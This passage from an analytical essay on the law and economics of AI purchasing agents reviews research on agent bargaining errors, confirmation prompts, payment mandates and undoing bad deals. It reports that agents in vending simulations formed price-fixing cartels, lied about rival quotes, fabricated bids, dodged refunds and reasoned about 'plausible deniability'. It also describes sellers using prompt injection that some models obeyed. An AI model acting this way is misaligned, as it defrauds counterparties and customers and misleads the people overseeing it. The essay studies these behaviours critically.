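A generous budget caused a different problem. Some sellers asked how much the buyer could spend and, when the buyer told them, quoted a price close to that figure. If the café chain's agent said it could pay £9.60 a kilogram, it might pay £9.50 for £8 coffee. The two DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided paying above retail, but the other four models all paid more than retail at least occasionally.

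Zhu and colleagues also found that buyers with small budgets won discounts almost nine percentage points larger, and concluded that agents bargain less hard when they have plenty of money. That may be true, but some of the gap arises because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only make a permitted deal at a discount. The low-budget average therefore leaves out most of the deals at full price.

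### Wrong price, wrong item

Agents also make mistakes when there is no haggling. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that showed eight products at a time and asked AI models to choose one. In one test the listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper. With a 1% discount, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheapest listing more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly cheaper listing about 9% of the time. Larger discounts made these errors much rarer. The newest models in the study almost always followed explicit instructions, such as a maximum price, a colour or a brand.

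A product's position on the page also strongly affected the models' choices. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up a row offset roughly a doubling of its price. Telling the models to ignore position barely reduced the effect, and it persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data. So an agent told to pay "a reasonable price" may pay more than it needs to because of the order in which a website lists suppliers.

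Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated a market with up to 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The customers wanted Mexican food or a building contractor. A customer might ask for crispy flautas at a place with outdoor seating and live music, and an order that lacked any one of these counted as worthless. The researchers measured each customer's benefit as the value of a suitable order minus the price paid, so an agent that bought the wrong thing lost its user the full price.

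When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 cut the customers' total benefit by about 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and they accepted the first offer they received between 60% and 100% of the time. This does not hurt the customer if the later offers are no better, but it lets a supplier win orders by replying faster instead of charging less.

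Quantity errors were rarer. One model, Qwen3-14B, sometimes kept buying for no apparent reason, which is the closest example in these experiments to the café chain's order for 5,000 kg.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. The agents worked from interviews lasting less than ten minutes and never checked a deal with the people they represented. One agent mistakenly bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

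English law would leave nearly all of these losses with the user, since a seller can't see a private budget or an unstated wish for outdoor seating.

### Would an agent notice an obvious pricing error?

Case A depends on what an agent does when it finds £8 coffee listed at £0.80, and none of these experiments tested that. Zhu and colleagues used real retail prices throughout. Allouah and colleagues changed prices at random but kept the changes small enough for the products to look normal. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a related decision, whether a shopping agent buys at once or asks the shopper to confirm.

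Allouah and colleagues' results allow a rough guess at how often an agent would choose a mispriced product. They fitted a standard statistical model of choice, which scores each product on its price, rating, position and other features. The higher a product's score, the more likely the agent is to choose it. In that model, cutting one product's price to a tenth multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 40 for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and by about 155 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If eight products were otherwise equally attractive, this price cut would raise the product's chance of being chosen from 12.5% to at least 85%.

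This extrapolates the model far beyond the prices the researchers tested. People like a lower price until it is so low that they suspect something is wrong with the offer, and an AI agent may do the same. A court would want to know at what price that suspicion begins, which these estimates can't show.

The missing experiment, which would test how an agent responds to an apparent pricing mistake, would be cheap to run. Researchers could give an agent a year of invoices for an item at around £8, show it a listing for the same item at £0.80, and record whether it buys, queries the price with the supplier or tells its user. They could vary the size of the error and add an innocent explanation, such as "clearance, best before Friday", to some listings. They should also vary the agent's instructions, because an agent told to pay as little as possible may ignore a suspicious price that it would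 otherwise report.

If most agents spotted the error, a café chain would struggle to argue in court that a reasonable buyer with the same software would have believed the price. If agents often spotted it and ordered anyway, judges would soon have to decide whether an agent's knowledge counts as its user's. If agents rarely spotted it, the chain's claim of innocence would be more believable.

### When something changes after the deal

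There is even less evidence on events like the warehouse fire. Bansal and colleagues kept their market the same throughout and suggest studying unexpected shocks in later work. The product in the haggling experiment never changed either, though the agents had to respond to new information from the other side. Some buyers kept asking for a discount after the seller had stated its lowest price, until the negotiation hit its 30-round limit. An agent that does this would be a poor choice for renegotiating a coffee contract after a frost. The behavior was most common among weaker models with small budgets.

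In Vending-Bench 2, a test from the AI evaluation company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the agent has to cope with delays, other disruptions and suppliers who try to exploit it. The headline score is the money the agent has at the end, averaged over five runs. A high score therefore shows that the agent coped with the year as a whole, but not whether it stopped paying a supplier that could no longer deliver.

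The agent can also change during a contract. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, Allouah and colleagues found that the model's preference switched from the bottom row of the page to the top. An agent with a standing instruction to buy coffee for a café chain every month could switch suppliers after such an update, even though nobody at the chain had changed anything.

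### What a weaker agent costs its user

In case C, a supplier's bot out-negotiated the café chain's agent. Zhu and colleagues measured this kind of mismatch by comparing DeepSeek-R1, which they treated as a strong model, with three weaker ones. When DeepSeek-R1 bargained with itself, the buyer got an average of 6.1% off the retail price. When GPT-3.5 replaced it as the buyer, the average discount fell to 3.0%. Weak sellers did much worse, with GPT-3.5 giving DeepSeek-R1 an average discount of 17.4%.

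The weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more than the strong buyer, and the weak sellers took in 7% to 14% less than the strong seller. These averages cover only the 39 cases that every pairing completed. The average price in those cases was about $1.4 million, so homes must dominate the results, which makes them a poor guide to prices for cheaper goods such as coffee.

Anthropic's market is a better guide because the employees who took part owned the goods and actually swapped some of them. Each had $100 to spend. In December 2025 the company ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model. Employees carried out the 186 deals made in one of these, the "real" market. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead.

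Across the four versions, an Opus seller got an average of $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid an average of $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its user roughly 12% or 13%. Opus got $65 for a broken folding bike that Haiku sold to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic notes that the averages may exaggerate the effect, because Opus may also have been better at finding promising trades. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so a user with a weak agent probably can't make up the difference by telling it to bargain harder.

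On the café chain's £4,000 order, a 12% gap would be about £480. The overcharge in case C is £3,000, not counting the renewal. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a somewhat weaker model would normally lead to a deal that bad, so a court faced with one would have reason to ask what else the supplier's bot had done.

### Did the losing users notice?

Mostly they did not. The employees rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When Anthropic asked them to rank the results, 17 ranked Opus's deals higher and 11 ranked Haiku's higher, a split that could easily be chance.

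With only 28 people, the test could have missed a modest preference for Opus. The employees may also have cared more about which items they got than about saving two or three dollars. But they saw the results of all four markets side by side, an advantage that real users lack. A café owner, for example, sees one invoice and doesn't know what a better agent would have paid.

People who never notice a bad deal will not try to set it aside, so any challenge would probably have to come from a regulator, as it did for Captain Cook College's students.

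### Sellers who write for the agent

A seller can also take advantage of an agent before any bargaining starts. Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to a shopping agent, and told it not to invent any features. Three quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but some of the others produced large gains. One phone case's share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases rose by 23.6 percentage points. No court would object to this kind of rewriting, because it is only good advertising.

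Bansal and colleagues also tested dishonest descriptions. Some restaurants claimed fake awards or made up customer reviews, and others warned of food poisoning at their rivals. A few used prompt injection, hiding commands in their descriptions that told customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics, but GPT-4o and two small open models were more vulnerable, and hidden commands often led them to place every order with the dishonest restaurant.

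Existing law covers most of this. In England, a false statement of fact that persuades someone to make a contract is misrepresentation, which usually makes the contract voidable. A fake award would qualify if it led the agent to place the order, but the user would first have to persuade a court that misleading the agent counts as misleading the user. A bare command to "always choose this restaurant" is harder to treat as misrepresentation because it isn't a statement of fact.

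Agents can also make false statements without any plan to deceive. In Anthropic's market, an agent arranging for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new home. The company suspects the model was playing the part of a person chatting online. This false statement was harmless, but an agent that invented a detail about a car's service history could lose its user the sale.

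### Agents that exploit a rival or a customer

The worst behaviour comes from Vending-Bench, especially its Arena version, in which several agents run competing vending machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing cartel there that raised the price of bottled water to $3. According to Futurism, it also sent rivals to expensive suppliers, later denied doing so, and sold KitKats and Snickers at a large markup to rivals that badly needed stock. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the model avoided paying refunds.

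Newer models did not steadily improve. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported fewer cartels and no sign of the earlier deception. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial relapse. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It also planned to make a rival depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the rival's prices. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

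Claude Opus 5 followed in July. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the model made up supplier bids and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. In the Arena, it broke 11 agreements with rival agents, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one, according to Vending Times (2026). Some of these may have been price-fixing agreements, which English and American courts would not enforce, so the count is weak evidence about whether an agent keeps lawful contracts.

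Cheating did not clearly lead to higher balances, either. Opus 5's record average balance of $11,182 came from the version in which an agent runs a business alone, according to TechFeed, although TechRepublic and Vending Times link it to the competition. In the Arena round, Opus 5 finished second with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol with about $7,400. Fable 5 came last in its own Arena contest, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

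The agents' written reasoning may interest a court more than their profits. Fable 5 wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run it considered proposing it as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". A model that can identify a rule and then look for a way round it might also recognise a pricing error and order before the supplier fixes it. This is a guess, because colluding with a rival differs from accepting a mistaken offer, but it is a good reason to test both whether agents notice an error and what they do next.

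A defender of these models could fairly say that they were playing a game. Vending-Bench scores an agent only on its final balance, so it rewards hard bargaining, and people bluff in games without cheating their real customers. The simulation also has no courts, and a rival that loses money can't take its business to a more honest trader next year. Fable 5 seemed to recognise that it was playing a game, since it wrote that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

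Tests with real customers are less common and involve less money. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, but that model is now far out of date. The employees' market used real goods and a newer model, but the participants were all colleagues, and some had asked their agents to be nice.

The vending results show that several recent models, when their only goal was profit, could exploit a desperate seller of a used roasting machine without anyone telling them to. The results can't show how often an agent would do this. The customers were simulated, but that isn't very reassuring, because an agent that works by email can only tell real customers from simulated ones by reading their messages.

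## When an agent should stop, ask or speak up

A court would look at the café chain's £0.80 order months later, if at all. Developers have to decide in advance what an agent should do about a suspicious listing, and some publish the instructions they give their agents.

### What developers tell their agents

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version required an agent to agree on a "scope of autonomy" with its user before acting alone. The scope covered what the agent could do, how much time and money it could spend, and when it had to pause. In one example, a user asks the agent to book everything for a business trip to London. The agent replies with dates, a hotel area, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for approval. The user had not mentioned a budget, so the agent proposed one.

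Once the user had agreed a scope, the agent could not go beyond it, even for the user's benefit. A café's agent with a 500 kg limit would have to ask before buying 600 kg at a bargain price. Within the scope, the agent was to prefer steps that were easy to reverse, and to check before any step with serious consequences if the user might have made a mistake. An agent told to delete old promotional emails would offer to archive them instead. OpenAI also warned that asking users to confirm trivial steps too often could teach them to approve everything.

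OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous version. Users can now override the rule on limiting side effects, which include spending money. Mowshowitz regretted this change, though according to an AI model he consulted, it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. Under the new text, a model should also check with the user when it expects that they might not endorse a request on reflection. The model can warn the user about a bad decision, but the user still makes the decision.

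Care is the most relevant of the new Spec's five values for people on the other side of a deal. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms. The coffee supplier is affected, but coffee traders may not have a settled norm about pointing out each other's typing errors.

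Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets a similar aim for its models, which should be helpful while avoiding unsafe, unethical or deceptive actions. Anthropic thinks a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. In a negotiation, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party but not represent that party's interests.

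These documents are evidence of what the companies want, but agents may behave differently. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

A payment system can enforce a pause whatever the model does, as ChatGPT Wallet does by requiring a security check for every purchase. Each approval also creates a record of what the user authorised, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). In case C, the user would see the £7,000 bill for coffee when reviewing the items and total, but might not see the two-year renewal or the ban on refunds, which are neither items nor part of the first total.

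### How a mandate becomes a purchase

If a user approves purchases in advance, sellers and banks need proof of what the user approved. A mandate is a digital record of what a user has authorised an agent to buy and within what limits. The user's device signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that nobody has altered it since.

Google announced a system of this kind, the Agent Payments Protocol, in September 2025. In the launch version, a purchase made while the café's owner is asleep would go roughly like this:

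1. The owner tells the agent what she wants. The agent turns this into an intent mandate, for example up to 500 kg of arabica at no more than £9 a kilogram, bought by Friday.
2. The owner reads the agent's version and signs it.
3. The agent finds a supplier, which puts together a cart listing the exact goods and price. The supplier signs the cart to commit itself to that offer.
4. The agent can accept a cart that meets the signed conditions. At £8.20 a kilogram it can go ahead, but at £9.10 it has to go back to the owner.
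5. A separate payment mandate informs the card network and the bank that an agent made the purchase and that the user was not present.

If the owner is awake and using the app, she signs the cart herself, so her signature covers the actual goods and price.

A mandate could also settle some arguments about authority, because it shows the supplier the agent's limit. But that could cost the user money. In Zhu and colleagues' haggling experiment, some sellers who learned a buyer's budget set their price close to it, and a supplier who can read "no more than £9" may do the same. It would be safer for the payment provider to check the price limit without showing it to the supplier.

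The £9 maximum doesn't catch the error in the £0.80 listing, because the price is below it. For that, the mandate would also need a minimum, such as an instruction to ask about any price less than half of the last invoice.

### Permission to spend and permission to judge

Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, objects that "authorization to spend is not authorization to judge". In her example, an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family holiday books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, then accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every seller supplied what the agent ordered. A signature can prove what the family approved, but not that the agent understood them or acted in their interest.

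Wagman, who founded an AI company, thinks an agent that needs a person to approve each purchase is only a faster checkout button. She would instead have mandates record the user's priorities, the trade-offs they accept and the conditions under which the agent must escalate a decision to a person before acting. For example, the agent would have to ask before buying anything nonrefundable.

That condition would work well, because software can check whether a fare is refundable. It can also check the distance to the beach against a limit, but only if the family thinks to set one. A form that tried to cover every way a holiday might disappoint them would take longer to fill in than the booking. Most people couldn't list them all in advance anyway, so the agent will still have to use its judgment for the rest.

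Wagman also wants the industry to settle in advance who pays when an agent stays within its budget but doesn't do what the user wanted. She suggests asking who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which is close to Posner and Rosenfield's test for burned workshops. Her precedent is the card industry, which shifted certain fraud losses to whichever party had not adopted chip technology. But checking whether a shop has a chip reader is much easier than establishing whether a family flew on the wrong weekend because their instruction was vague or because the model misread a clear one.

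### When is a question worth its cost?

Asking a person takes time and sometimes loses the deal, so an agent needs some way to decide when a question is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the deal is defective and *L* the loss if it is. The user can recover a share *r* of that loss afterwards. If the agent goes ahead without asking, the expected loss is:

p × (1 − r) × L

Now suppose the agent asks first. The question costs *c*, and the person catches a defect with probability *d*. Defects that the person misses still cause a loss, so the expected total is:

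c + p × (1 − d) × (1 − r) × L

Asking is cheaper when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

p × d × (1 − r) × L > c

American lawyers may recognise the reasoning from *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent.

Suppose the café's agent is about to place an order that has a 2% chance of containing a problem that would lose £10,000. If asked, the owner would catch the problem 80% of the time, but asking takes £25 worth of her time. If she could recover 90% of the loss, asking would save only £16 on average, so the agent should order without asking. If she could recover nothing, asking would save £160 on average, so the agent should ask. With these figures, asking is worthwhile if she could recover less than about 84% of the loss.

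The same calculations can set a spending threshold. The agent should ask before spending more than roughly £1,560 if none of the money is recoverable, or about £15,600 if 90% is. A single limit for all purchases, such as "ask above £1,000", would produce many pointless questions about refundable orders.

The agent can also buy better terms instead of asking. For example, the supplier might charge £5 extra for the right to cancel and recover 90% of the £10,000.

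| What the agent does | Cost up front | Expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders at once on nonrefundable terms | £0 | £200 | £200 |
| Asks first, then orders on nonrefundable terms | £25 | £40 | £65 |
| Orders at once and pays for the right to cancel | £5 | £20 | £25 |

The right to cancel is the least burdensome of the three options here, and it doesn't require the owner to be available while the agent makes the deal. But it depends on someone noticing the defect before the right expires.

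### Where the formula misleads

The least reliable number is *p*, because the agent has to estimate it. If the agent reads the £2 price of a 250-gram bag as the price of a kilogram, it will think it has found cheap coffee and see no reason to doubt the order. Agents often don't notice their own mistakes, so a rule that depends on an agent's doubts will miss some of the worst ones.

Fixed triggers can fill part of this gap. Ordinary software could stop any order that is from a new supplier, is for more than twice the usual quantity, or has a price far above or below the last invoice. In the misread bag example, the price check would stop the order, because £2 a kilogram is a quarter of what the chain normally pays.

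Errors that recur across many users need different treatment. Suppose 100,000 people use the same shopping agent, and each is about to place a nonrefundable £100 order. If each order has a 2% chance of being a total loss, and asking the user has an 80% chance of preventing that loss, a question is worth £1.60 to each user, so the agent shouldn't ask any of them.

If 2% of the orders are wrong for unrelated reasons, that answer is correct. But the 2% might instead be the chance that a new software update has made all 100,000 orders wrong. In that case, one person at the agent's provider could check a single order for £25, with an expected saving of £160,000. No agent can tell from its own order whether an error is shared, so the provider has to monitor for shared errors.

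Averages are also a poor guide to losses that would ruin someone. A £10,000 mistake that a chain of 50 shops can absorb might close a single café, so the café's owner could sensibly want the agent to ask even if the calculated value of asking is below £25.

The formula can't give the agent authority it lacks, either. If the owner has set a limit of 500 kg, an order for 600 kg needs her approval however profitable it looks. And because *L* counts only the user's losses, an agent following the formula would stay silent in case A. The café chain risks almost nothing by ordering at £0.80, since the worst likely outcome is a refund, but the supplier could lose £3,600.

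### Do agents ask at the right moments?

Before releasing Operator, an early agent that used websites for people, OpenAI tested a version without safeguards on 100 typical tasks. It made 13 errors, according to the *Operator System Card* (2025). Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five were irreversible or fairly serious. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation before risky steps. On 607 test tasks covering 20 kinds of risky action, it asked 92% of the time on average.

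OpenAI estimated that its safeguards reduced harmful errors by about 90%. This looks optimistic, since a confirmation prevents an error only if the user notices it. The 92% figure also doesn't show how often the agent asked unnecessarily, so an agent could score 100% by asking before every click, which would make it impractical to use.

In *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023), Ruan and colleagues ran agents through 144 test cases with simulated tools and instructions that left out important details. Even the safest agent failed in a potentially harmful way 23.9% of the time. The models are out of date, but the design is still useful because real users often leave out details.

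A later test measured both kinds of error. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a mode in which a second AI model decides whether to block each action. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that this checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted. Because the second sample was so small, the true miss rate could be quite different.

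All three tests mostly concern computer tasks. Deleting the wrong file is like sending an irreversible payment, but a bad contract can look normal when the agent signs it. An agent that learns to pause before every command that deletes something might still accept a two-year renewal without hesitation.

### People who approve without reading

Anthropic also reported that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, and a careful reader would have approved those too. So we can't tell from the approval rate alone whether users read the requests or how many bad ones they approved.

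Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole. That makes sense for a program that is still being written, because people can repair it later, but a buyer who steps in after the agent has paid may be too late.

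Hospitals have had this problem for longer, with prescribing software that warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode 49% to 96% of these warnings. Many overrides were medically justified, but the researchers worried that seeing so many unimportant warnings led doctors to dismiss important ones too.

People respond to some warnings, contrary to the common belief that they ignore them all. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million security warnings in the Chrome and Firefox browsers. Chrome users clicked through 70% of warnings about a site's security certificate, but fewer than a quarter of those about malware or fraud. False alarms probably explain part of the difference, because certificate warnings often appeared on harmless sites.

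In the asking formula, fatigue lowers *d*, the share of defects the owner catches. On the nonrefundable £10,000 order, a question saves £160 when she catches 80% of defects, but only £20 when she catches 10%, which is less than the £25 the question costs. Every needless question therefore makes the next one less useful, because she is less likely to read it.

The wording of a question probably matters too. An owner can easily say yes to "Approve £400 to the coffee supplier?" without thinking. The agent could instead write, "This supplier charged £8 a kilogram last month and now lists £0.80. Order, ask the supplier or cancel?" This tells her about the price drop, which she needs to know, and leaves no obvious answer to choose by habit.

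Providers could measure *d* directly by occasionally sending users a fake request with an obvious defect, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into baggage scans. Users who approved the fake would get a message and lose no money. Unlike approval rates, the results would show whether users were noticing defects.

### The tobacco buyer who knew about the peace

Sometimes the agent notices that the other side has made the mistake. The leading American case on whether a buyer can keep quiet is *Laidlaw v Organ* (1817). One morning in February 1815, Hector Organ, a New Orleans merchant, learned that Britain and the United States had signed a peace treaty. The British naval blockade had kept tobacco prices low, and peace would raise them. Before the news became public later that morning, Organ agreed to buy 111 large barrels of tobacco from Peter Laidlaw's firm. The firm's representative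 asked whether there was any news that might affect the price, and apparently got no useful answer. The price of tobacco then rose by 30% to 50%, and the firm took its barrels back.

Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for the US Supreme Court, held that a buyer did not have to reveal outside news of this kind. He thought a duty to disclose would be hard to keep within proper limits when both sides could have found out for themselves. But neither side could say or do anything to mislead the other, and the court ordered a new trial so that a jury could consider whether Organ had done so.

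An AI agent will often face the question Organ did. If a supplier asks whether it knows of anything that might affect coffee prices, and it has just read about a frost in Brazil, it can decline to discuss its user's information, but it can't answer "no". In the vending machine tests, Claude Fable 5 invented a quote from a competitor, which would easily fail Marshall's test.

### Kronman's defence of silence

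In *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (1978), the legal scholar Anthony Kronman gave an economic justification for letting a party to a deal stay silent about some of what it knows. He distinguished information that people work to get from information they come across by chance. A mining company may spend heavily on surveys to find out which farms have copper under them. If it had to tell each farmer before buying, the farmer would raise the price, the company could not recover the cost of the surveys, and companies would have little reason to look for copper. Someone who overhears the same fact on a bus has spent nothing to learn it, so requiring them to disclose it would not discourage such searches.

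Kronman explained why courts release a party from a contract when the other side noticed its obvious mistake. A client may need years of experience to recognise that a builder's bid is far too low. But people gain that experience to run their businesses, and they would still want it if the law required them to point out mistakes.

That reasoning closely fits the case of the £0.80 coffee. The café chain gave its agent a year of invoices so that the agent could judge prices, and comparing the listing with them takes almost no effort. A duty to query the price would not make the chain stop keeping invoices.

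Kronman's distinction works less well for a bot built to hunt for pricing errors. The bot's owner has invested money in finding them, so the distinction gives the owner some claim to profit in silence. But the investment produces very little of value to anyone else. A survey that finds copper leads to a mine, whereas finding a misplaced decimal point only moves £3,600 from the supplier to the buyer. The economist Jack Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971) had already shown that people can profit from learning something early even when society gains nothing from it. The same objection applies to Organ's news, because everyone in New Orleans would have had it within hours.

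### When silence counts as a lie

Section 161 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* treats silence about a fact as equivalent to a statement that the fact does not exist, but only in four situations:

- The party knows that disclosure is necessary to keep something it said earlier from being misleading.
- The party knows that disclosure would correct the other side's mistake about a basic assumption of the contract, and keeping quiet would breach good faith and reasonable standards of fair dealing.
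- The party knows that disclosure would correct the other side's mistake about what a written document contains or does.
- A relationship of trust entitles the other side to know.

If silence counts as a false statement under this section, the other side may be able to avoid the contract for misrepresentation. The second situation is the most relevant to the coffee, and its wording is deliberately vague. Under the Restatement's commentary, a buyer doesn't ordinarily have to reveal facts that make a property worth more than the seller thinks. The case for disclosure is much stronger when the seller accidentally misstates the price, because the seller never meant to offer those terms.

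Section 161 also depends on what a party knows so, like the law of mistake, it raises doubt about whether a user counts as knowing what their agent has discovered. English law has no general duty to disclose, so a buyer can usually keep quiet, and the supplier has to rely on the rule in *Hartog* about mistaken terms.

### Whose side is the agent on?

The best argument for silence is that the café chain's agent works for the chain, and users need to trust that an agent won't give away their advantages. An employee who kept telling suppliers to raise their prices would soon be fired. Much of ordinary trade depends on one side knowing more about value than the other, and an agent that corrected every underpriced listing would make careful shopping pointless. Sellers might also check their prices less if they could rely on their customers' software to do it for them.

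A low price isn't always an error. Shops sell old stock at a loss, and an agent that queried every discount would annoy sellers and miss sales while it waited for replies.

An agent has the strongest reason to speak up when the error is obvious and easy to fix. The supplier can correct a decimal point in a minute, while unwinding a delivered order takes weeks. Human professionals already accept some limits on loyalty to their clients in such cases. In 1986 the American Bar Association's ethics committee considered a lawyer who notices that the other side has accidentally left an agreed term out of the final contract. It advised the lawyer to point out the omission, and thought the client's permission was unnecessary because the client had no right to benefit from a typing error.

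That example is narrower than it looks, because both sides had already agreed the missing term, whereas the café chain and its supplier have agreed nothing yet about this order. Still, an agent could sensibly query apparent slips in a price, quantity or unit, and keep its views about value and the future to itself. A woman selling a coffee grinder who types £90 when her earlier messages mentioned £900 has made a slip. If she thinks the grinder is worth £90, she has misjudged its value, and the agent need not correct her as long as it doesn't mislead her or exploit a serious weakness.

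Some users will tell their agents never to question a low price. An agent could follow that instruction when it is unclear whether the price is a mistake, but explain the problem to the user and decline to order when the mistake is obvious. OpenAI's approach is instead to warn users and then let them decide, at least where only the user stands to lose. But here the loss would fall on the seller, who has had no warning.

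The conflict with loyalty is often smaller than it seems. The agent can ask the supplier, "Is £0.80 a kilogram correct?" without revealing the chain's budget or plans. If the supplier confirms the price, the chain gets its bargain and written evidence against any later claim that it knew about a mistake.

If the supplier corrects the price, the chain loses a bargain that it was unlikely to keep. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the supplier would cancel the £0.80 order before delivery, and a 50% chance that the chain would have to give up the saving if the coffee did arrive. Staying silent would then gain the chain £180 on average. But if a cancellation left the shops short of coffee for a day and cost them £250 in lost sales, the average loss from that risk alone would be £225, which is more than the gain.

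## How an executed deal can be undone

In case C, the café chain's agent paid £7,000 for coffee worth £4,000, and the coffee has arrived. Even if an English court found the deal unconscionable, the chain could lose its right to rescind because of later events. Most unwanted purchases never reach a court, and buyers who recover their money do so through a return, a cancellation or a card dispute.

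### Losing the right to rescind

A buyer who carries on with a contract after learning what is wrong with it has affirmed it. In *Long v Lloyd* (1958), the buyer of a lorry found faults on an early trip. He let the seller pay half the cost of a repair and sent the lorry out again, but it broke down. The Court of Appeal held that he could no longer return the lorry.

An agent can affirm a deal without anyone deciding to. The café's owner might complain about the £14 price on Monday, and the agent might then place the next monthly order under the same contract on Tuesday. She has a partial answer in *Peyman v Lanjani* (1985), which established that people don't affirm a contract unless they know they have a right to end it. But a supplier that had already roasted the coffee could argue that it was entitled to rely on the new order. The safest course is to suspend the agent's dealings under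 a contract as soon as anyone disputes it.

Keeping the goods can also bind a buyer to an order its agent had no authority to place. If the agent ordered 5,000 kg without permission, and the chain sold the coffee after finding out, the chain would have ratified the order, meaning adopted it as its own. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) lists ratification among the ways companies could become bound by contracts their AI agents negotiate.

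Delay can have the same effect as affirmation. In *Leaf v International Galleries* (1950), a man bought a painting that the gallery had honestly but wrongly described as a Constable. He discovered the error five years later, when he tried to sell the painting, and the Court of Appeal held that he was too late to rescind. A user whose agent files every invoice and reports only monthly totals could easily go that long without discovering a similar error.

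Resale is a more urgent problem. If the buyer under a voidable contract sells the goods to an innocent third party before the seller rescinds, the seller normally can't get them back. In *Car and Universal Finance v Caldwell* (1965), a fraudster bought a Jaguar with a worthless cheque. The owner couldn't find him but told the police and a motoring organisation the next day, and the Court of Appeal held that this was enough to cancel the sale before anyone else bought the car. Software can send a notice within seconds of spotting a problem, but it can also resell within seconds, as B2C2's program did. (If the first contract was void, the later buyer usually has no such protection, because the agent never owned what it sold.)

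The remaining obstacle is that the parties may be unable to return what they received, though courts have become more flexible about this. In *Salt v Stratstone* (2015), a dealer sold a Cadillac as "brand new" when it was two years old and had been in a collision. The Court of Appeal let the buyer return it, even though it had since lost value. A judge might similarly let the café chain pay £4,000 for the coffee its customers have drunk and recover the other £3,000, but English courts are more cautious when none of the goods can be returned.

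Money can also be hard to recover once the recipient has spent it. Since *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), an innocent recipient in England has been able to resist repayment to the extent that having to repay would now be unfair. If the agent sends £4,000 to the wrong charity, and the charity spends it on a project it would not otherwise have run, the chain may recover little or nothing.

### Six ways to get the money back

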